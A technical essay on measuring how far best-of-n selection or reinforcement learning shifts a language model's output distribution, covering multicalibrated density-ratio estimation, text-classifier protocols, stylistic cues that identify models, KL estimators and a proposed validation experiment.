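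Let $C$ contain the outputs whose first bit is 1. Selection makes $C$ 1.25 times as common, and the reweighted base reproduces this increase. But three fifths of the selected outputs in $C$ are 10 and the rest are 11, so the estimated ratio averages $0.6\times0.9375 + 0.4\times1.5625 = 1.19$ over them, below the required 1.25. This can happen because multi-accuracy controls averages over base outputs in $C$, and the selected outputs, which the sandwiching bounds concern, can be distributed differently within $C$. The method detects only 0.063 of the 0.304 nats of KL divergence.

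The shortfall compounds when outputs consist of many independent pairs. With 14 pairs the estimated average is less than half the required minimum, and with 45 pairs it is less than a tenth. A similar example violates the upper bound by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Multicalibrated partitions

*Multicalibration* is the stronger condition that Gopalan and colleagues propose. They divide all possible outputs into non-overlapping cells and give every output in a cell $S$ the same ratio, $w(S) = p(S)/q(S)$. The partition is multicalibrated to within $\alpha$ if, for every cell $S$ and every set $C$ in the collection,

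$$\big|\,p(C \mid S) - q(C \mid S)\,\big| \le \alpha$$

Inside a cell, no test in the collection can separate selected outputs from base outputs by more than $\alpha$. Ordinary calibration requires only that the ratio be right for each cell as a whole.

The sandwiching bounds follow in a few steps. Take $\alpha = 0$, so that the true ratio averages exactly $w(S)$ over the base outputs in both $C$ and $S$. Averaging the product $w\,r$ over all base outputs in $C$ therefore gives

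$$\mathbb{E}_q[w\,r \mid C] = \mathbb{E}_q[w^2 \mid C]$$

This is at least $(p(C)/q(C))^2$, because a mean square is at least the square of the mean. It is also at most $\mathbb{E}_q[r^2 \mid C]$, because averaging the true ratio within each cell cannot increase its mean square. Dividing all three quantities by $p(C)/q(C)$ turns averages over base outputs into averages over selected outputs, which gives the sandwich.

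To find such a partition, the algorithm starts with a single cell and trains a classifier from the collection to separate selected from base outputs inside it. If the classifier finds a set whose conditional probabilities differ by at least a threshold $\alpha'$, the algorithm splits the cell along that set. It repeats this in every cell and merges cells with similar ratios when there are too many. It stops when no classifier finds a large enough difference.

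In best-of-16, a first split at rank 0.831 gives the same 1.49 nats as the KL bound from one threshold. Splitting the upper cell at rank 0.933 raises this to 1.68, and no partition can take it above the true 1.835. Each split of a cell $S$ adds at least $2p(S)\alpha'^2$ nats and each merge loses little, so the process has to end. (The paper claims twice this gain per split, which is more than Pinsker's inequality gives, but correcting it changes only the constants.)

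On the pseudorandom generator, the algorithm would stop immediately with one cell and a ratio of 1. This estimate satisfies the sandwiching bounds because every efficiently testable set is about as common after selection as before, and 1 is far below the upper limit of $2^{128}$. The estimate is accurate for every set in the collection even though it is wrong by a factor of $2^{128}$ on each selected string.

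The guarantee is weak for rare sets. With a tolerance of $\alpha$, the upper bound can fail by as much as $3\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]/p(C)$. For best-of-16 and $\alpha = 0.01$, this error is at most 0.3 for the top tenth of the ranking, but it can reach 25 for a set that holds 1% of winners, even though no true ratio exceeds 16. The algorithm would miss the rare region $A$ entirely, because the probabilities of $A$ before and after selection differ by only 0.0001.

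Very large ratios are also a problem because they occur where base samples are scarce. The practical version of the algorithm therefore allows two exceptional cells in which the tests don't have to fail. One has base probability at most $\beta$, however many selected outputs it holds, and its counterpart is rare after selection.

The algorithm's resource requirements are polynomial but high. With $\alpha' = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the formulas allow for about 200,000 cells, and the algorithm might have to train inside a cell that holds one output in 85 million. These are worst-case figures, and a few splits on sensible features might already be useful.

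Later work on related problems looks for conditions with lower computational complexity. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) connects multicalibration to *pseudoentropy*, the amount of randomness that a distribution appears to have to a given class of tests. (The output of the 128-bit generator appears to have 256 bits.) *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) shows that a condition weaker than multicalibration is enough to characterise pseudoentropy and avoids doubly exponential complexity. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) obtains a result about hard-to-predict inputs from ordinary calibration plus a weighted form of multi-accuracy, with complexity similar to that of multi-accuracy alone. Neither 2025 result is about density ratios, so obtaining the sandwiching bounds with lower complexity would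 need its own proof.

An analyst can also keep an ordinary classifier and measure how far it is from multicalibration on a chosen list of groups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single-number measure that avoids sorting predictions into bins. It gives more weight to groups with a higher signal-to-noise ratio, because without that weighting the measure became noisy on the paper's data.

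## Applying the method to language-model outputs

So far the classifier has mostly had an easy input, the rank of an output. With real text the analyst usually has no rank to give it. Each output answers a particular prompt, lengths vary, and a habit such as opening with "Certainly!" can identify a model without revealing anything about quality. A workable protocol has seven steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. For each one, draw equal numbers of selected and base outputs, with the same inference software and token limit.
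2. Write down which differences count as part of the shift, and remove the others from both samples.
3. Divide the prompts into training, calibration and test sets, keeping all outputs for a prompt in the same set.
4. Fine-tune a pretrained language model as the classifier, with the prompt and the output as its input.
5. On one half of the calibration set, fit a correction to the logits. On the other half, decide whether to use the correction and choose a threshold.
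6. On the test set, compute the NWJ bound, the plug-in estimate, the balanced accuracy and the KL bound from the chosen threshold.
7. Resample whole prompts to get intervals, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

### Why both samples need the same prompts

Let $w(c)$ be the share of prompt $c$ in the data. If both samples contain the same prompts in the same proportions, the ratio for a prompt and output together is

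$$\frac{w(c)\,p(x\mid c)}{w(c)\,q(x\mid c)} = \frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}$$

The classifier's odds then estimate how selection changed the answers to that prompt, and the KL divergence is the average over prompts.

In logged data, the selected and base outputs often come from different mixes of prompts. Suppose a developer keeps only answers that pass a check, and half the prompts are easy, with a 90% pass rate, while the other half are hard, with a 10% pass rate. Easy prompts then account for 90% of the kept answers, and a classifier given only the prompt would estimate a KL divergence of 0.37 nats between the kept and base distributions. The analyst can avoid this by drawing one base output from the same prompt for each kept answer.

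Splitting outputs into training and test sets at random, instead of by prompt, can bias the classifier's measured accuracy. With one selected and one base output per prompt, the selected output is often in the training set while the base output is in the test set. A classifier that has memorised the prompt as "selected" then misclassifies the base output, so accuracy can fall below chance. If some prompts have many outputs from one distribution and few from the other, memorising prompts raises accuracy instead. Near-copies of a prompt should be kept in the same set for the same reason.

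The inference software matters because it slightly changes a model's probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test to check which model a company's interface is serving. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied this kind of test to smaller models with quantised weights, which are stored at lower precision to save memory. The test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Yet the measured distance between copies of the same model could be quite large, even at a reputable provider. A test can therefore miss a real change to the model but detect a change of software.

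### Surface cues in model outputs

The best evidence on text classifiers comes from a slightly different task, identifying which model wrote a response. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLM2vec, a text-embedding model, on 10,000 outputs from each of five 2024 chat models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek). On 1,000 validation outputs per model, the classifier identified the source 97.1% of the time.

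They then altered the text in several ways and trained new classifiers on each altered version. The table shows the accuracies in per cent for the chat models and for four base models that had only been pretrained.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 75.4 |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9 | 68.3 |
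| Formatting only | 73.1 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 74.0 |
| Summarised by another model | 58.1 | 44.7 |
| Guessing | 20 | 25 |

The classifiers' accuracy comes from more than one cue. Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify the source of a chat model's response, but classifiers also keep most of their accuracy after paraphrasing, which changes the words. Given only the first token of a chat response, they identified the source about half the time. In tests on instruction-tuned models, classifiers trained on one collection of prompts were at least 88% accurate on three others, so the cues also carried over to new prompts.

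To exclude formatting differences, an analyst can strip the formatting from both samples before estimating the divergence. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence after stripping can't exceed the original divergence. The same holds for random transformations, such as having another model paraphrase both samples.

Asking the models to write without formatting is not equivalent, because the new instruction changes both distributions. Sun and colleagues also tried this, and accuracy on four instruction-tuned models fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when they requested plain text and to 93.0% when they set a 100-word limit.

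Length is harder to remove. Cutting every output at 200 tokens hides differences after that point, but the classifier can still see which outputs stopped earlier. A token limit during generation also leaves a cue, since an answer that hits the limit often ends mid-sentence. One option is to measure length separately. The full KL divergence equals the divergence between the two length distributions plus the average divergence among selected and base outputs of equal length. A histogram can estimate the length term, and reporting it next to the full estimate shows roughly how much of the shift is about length. (Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the rest.)

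### Choosing and calibrating the text classifier

The choice of pretrained model matters most when the differences between outputs are subtle. On the chat models, LLM2vec was 97.1% accurate and BERT, an older encoder, was 91.1% accurate. The gap was much wider on the base models, where LLM2vec was 87.3% accurate and BERT 66.0%. Logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs is a useful first check, since it was 85.5% accurate on the chat models and the analyst can see which words have the largest weights. Accuracy levelled off at about 10,000 training outputs per model.

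An accurate classifier can still give wrong density ratios. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Training for Text Generation with Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) describes classifiers used to estimate these ratios as typically poorly calibrated, so that they need frequent recalibration, and suggests fitting the ratio directly instead. But the usual losses for direct fitting are also classifier losses, so the resulting ratios should be checked for calibration as well.

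### Different models and different samples from one model

Training often makes a model's outputs easy to distinguish from those of its base. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished outputs from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with 96.8% accuracy. With balanced classes, this implies a TV of at least 0.936. The KL bound from one threshold is at least 2.7 nats, however the errors divide between the two classes. In their other experiments, instruction-tuned models answered dialogue prompts and base models continued web text. If this comparison did the same, some of the accuracy reflects the difference in prompts.

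Changing only how one model's outputs are sampled is much harder to detect. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier separated greedy decoding from ordinary sampling with 59.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was 50.0%, no better than guessing, when separating ordinary sampling from top-k sampling, which draws only from the $k$ most likely tokens.

The greedy result is a good test case because we know roughly what the true divergence is. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it gives one fixed answer per prompt. If ordinary sampling picks each of those tokens with probability 0.9, it reproduces a 300-token greedy answer about once in 50 trillion attempts. The KL divergence of greedy decoding from ordinary sampling is then $300\ln(1/0.9) = 31.6$ nats and TV is almost exactly 1, but an accuracy of 59.6% only implies that TV is at least 0.19. Someone with the model could tell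 greedy answers from sampled ones almost perfectly by regenerating the greedy answer and checking for a match.

Best-of-n also chooses among one model's own samples, so the selected samples probably resemble the base outputs more than outputs from different companies' models resemble each other. Accuracy of 97% at identifying the source model is therefore weak evidence of how much of a best-of-16 shift a classifier would recover.

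### Ratios over an agent's steps

Far less data can be enough when the input is a few informative numbers instead of text. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates density ratios for language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps. A second model, the verifier, scores each step. The ratio compares the distribution of score sequences from failed runs with that from successful runs, rather than a selected distribution with its base.

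At each step, a separate logistic regression uses the scores so far to predict whether the run will succeed. Its odds, corrected for class sizes, estimate the density ratio. The method stops a run when this ratio passes a threshold. A few hundred labelled runs were enough to fit the ratios and set the threshold.

With exact ratios, a threshold of $1/\alpha$ would stop at most a fraction $\alpha$ of successful runs. With estimated ratios, a close variant of this rule exceeded that limit on several of the six datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They reserve some successful runs, record the highest ratio each one reaches, and set the threshold high enough that, with a chosen confidence, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of new successful runs will exceed it. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with $\alpha = 0.4$, this method caught 78% of failing runs and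 stopped 31% of successful ones. The variant caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 41% of successful ones, slightly over the limit.

Setting a threshold this way takes a minimum amount of data, however good the ratios are. For a total false-alarm limit of 5%, divided as in their experiments, the method needs at least 116 reserved successful runs, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

An analyst could use this approach to measure selection if she has reward-model scores for both the base and selected samples. A logistic regression on an output's rank needs few examples, as the best-of-16 case shows. But it measures only the shift in the score, and reinforcement learning can change much else about the outputs.

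### Why sequence-level KL tends to grow with length

A language model writes one token at a time, so the KL divergence between two models splits into a contribution from each position. Let $x_{<t}$ be the tokens before position $t$. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the decomposition

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

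Each term in the sum compares the two models' next-token distributions after the same text. No term is negative, so extending the outputs never lowers the total. If tuning changes the next-token distribution by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the divergence is 4 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 1,000.

Best-of-n is an exception, because its KL divergence can't exceed $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ at any length. For best-of-16 this bound is 1.835 nats, or about 0.009 nats per token in a 200-token answer and 0.002 in a 1,000-token answer. Total KL therefore depends on both the kind of selection and the length of the outputs, so using it to compare two tuned models can favour the one that writes shorter answers.

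When a shift is too large for a classifier to estimate reliably, the analyst can cut the outputs in both samples after 50, 100 and 200 tokens and estimate the divergence at each length. This divergence is a lower bound on the divergence of the full outputs, and at shorter lengths it is less likely to exceed the $\ln N$ limit on guarantees. Classifier accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the length, because KL can keep growing after accuracy has nearly reached its maximum. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy began to level off at around 256 tokens.

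### Log-probabilities as a benchmark

On open models, the average log-ratio over selected outputs gives a benchmark for the classifier. This Monte Carlo estimate uses only the token the model drew at each position. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell replace that token's log-ratio with its average over every possible next token, given the same preceding text. This averaging, called *Rao–Blackwellisation*, keeps the estimate unbiased, can't increase its variance, and ensures it is never negative. It adds little computation because a language model already produces a probability for every possible next token.

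They tested it on a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews. They tuned this model to write positive reviews using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. For each of 512 prompts, they drew 4,000 outputs from the tuned model. The estimates below are averages over the prompts, with their standard deviations.

| Estimator | One output per prompt | Ten outputs per prompt |
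|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Monte Carlo plus $q/p - 1$ | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The Rao–Blackwellised estimator needs about half as many outputs as plain Monte Carlo for the same precision. In a reinforcement learning experiment that trained 18 models with each estimator, the Rao–Blackwellised runs produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL.

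The estimator in the last row is common in reinforcement-learning software because it is never negative. The added term averages zero in theory, but it becomes very large when the tuned model produces an output that was much more likely under the original model. For best-of-16, the added term is $1/r - 1$, which has infinite variance over winners because $r = 16u^{15}$ is tiny at low ranks.

Best-of-n has no next-token distribution of its own, so the Rao–Blackwellised estimator doesn't apply to it directly. If outputs rarely repeat, the formula supplies the benchmark. For repetitive outputs, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the winner's base probability, $\varepsilon$:

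$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The analyst averages this over winners. For best-of-16, the average is 1.835 nats when $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, 1.76 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.69 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The average is conjectured never to be below the true divergence. This is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

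Kulynych and Asoodeh's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also relied on known log-probabilities, so it didn't test a classifier. They used 500 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks and answers of up to 512 tokens. Another language model judged whether each answer complied with the request.

For a version with 4-bit weights, the actual compliance rate on one benchmark was close to the predicted lower limit. Wide limits can therefore be a reason to test a model again. Researchers could also check whether a classifier gives similar limits using samples from the same versions of the model, without the log-probabilities.

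### An experiment that seems to be missing

No published study seems to have trained a classifier on best-of-n or reinforcement-learned text and compared its estimate with the known KL divergence, though some work comes close. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) estimates the density ratio between preferred answers and a reference model's answers. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) trains a discriminator to estimate the density ratio between a fast text generator's outputs and those of the slower one it imitates, then uses the ratio as a reward for training the fast generator.

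The missing experiment could use an open 8-billion-parameter model, an open reward model and 20,000 prompts that call for answers of about 200 tokens. For each prompt, the model would generate 256 candidates for the reward model to score, plus one more output as the base sample. The selected output would be the highest-scoring of the first $n$ candidates, for $n$ = 4, 16, 64 and 256. This would require about 5.1 million outputs, or a billion tokens.

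The proposed experiment uses 12,000 prompts for training, 3,000 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. It trains classifiers with roughly 0.1, 1 and 8 billion parameters, each size on 1,000, 4,000 and 12,000 of the training prompts, which gives nine classifiers for each $n$ before repeats with different seeds. It also compares base outputs with other base outputs, which should give zero.

The table shows the expected results, with divergences in nats. The standard error is for the NWJ bound with the correct ratio and one base output and one selected output per test prompt. The last two columns give the NWJ bound for weaker classifiers, whose logits are assumed to be linear in a signal. Among base answers to the same prompt, this signal is assumed to be jointly Gaussian with the reward, with a correlation of 0.8 or 0.5.

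| $n$ | True KL | Best accuracy | Standard error | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 73.6% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 89.0% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 96.1% | 0.08 | 1.76 | 0.69 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 98.7% | 0.16 | 2.56 | 1.00 |

The weaker classifiers recover only about 55% and 21% of the true divergence. This would be easy to miss without the second column, because their estimates show no sign of levelling off as $n$ grows.

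A classifier that could reproduce the reward exactly might still get the density ratio wrong. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the ratio depends on an answer's rank among base answers to that prompt. A score of 7 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Suppose rewards are Gaussian and half of their variance comes from differences between prompts. A classifier whose logit is linear in the raw reward would then estimate the KL divergence for best-of-16 as 0.78 nats instead of 1.84.

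The classifier has to estimate how well the base model usually does on each prompt. To help with this, each input can include a few extra base-model answers to the same prompt, drawn independently of the answer being tested. These extra answers have the same distribution for both labels, so they don't change the correct ratio.

A control classifier should receive rewards instead of text, both for the answer under test and for the extra answers. If it recovers most of the divergence but the text classifiers don't, those classifiers have failed to learn the reward from the text. If the control also misses much of the divergence, the problem may be in the sampling, the calibration or the small number of extra answers.

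A second part of the experiment would use checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run, with the Rao–Blackwellised estimate as the known answer. Early checkpoints are the most useful because their divergence from the base is smaller, which allows a more precise NWJ estimate. With 5,000 base outputs, even with the correct ratio, the NWJ bound has a standard error of at least 0.06 nats at a divergence of 3 nats and at least 0.41 nats at 6.76 nats, the divergence in the GPT-2 experiment.

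Text classifiers may well do better on these checkpoints than on best-of-n at the same KL, because reinforcement learning can introduce easily spotted stylistic patterns. If so, results from tuned models would overstate how well classifiers measure best-of-n, and the two cases would need separate validation.

An easier first attempt could use existing data instead of generating new text. *Model Equality Testing* comes with a public set of a million completions from five models and their variants, including quantised and watermarked ones. Where the weights and sampling settings are public, an analyst could compute the log-probabilities and use them to check a classifier's estimate.
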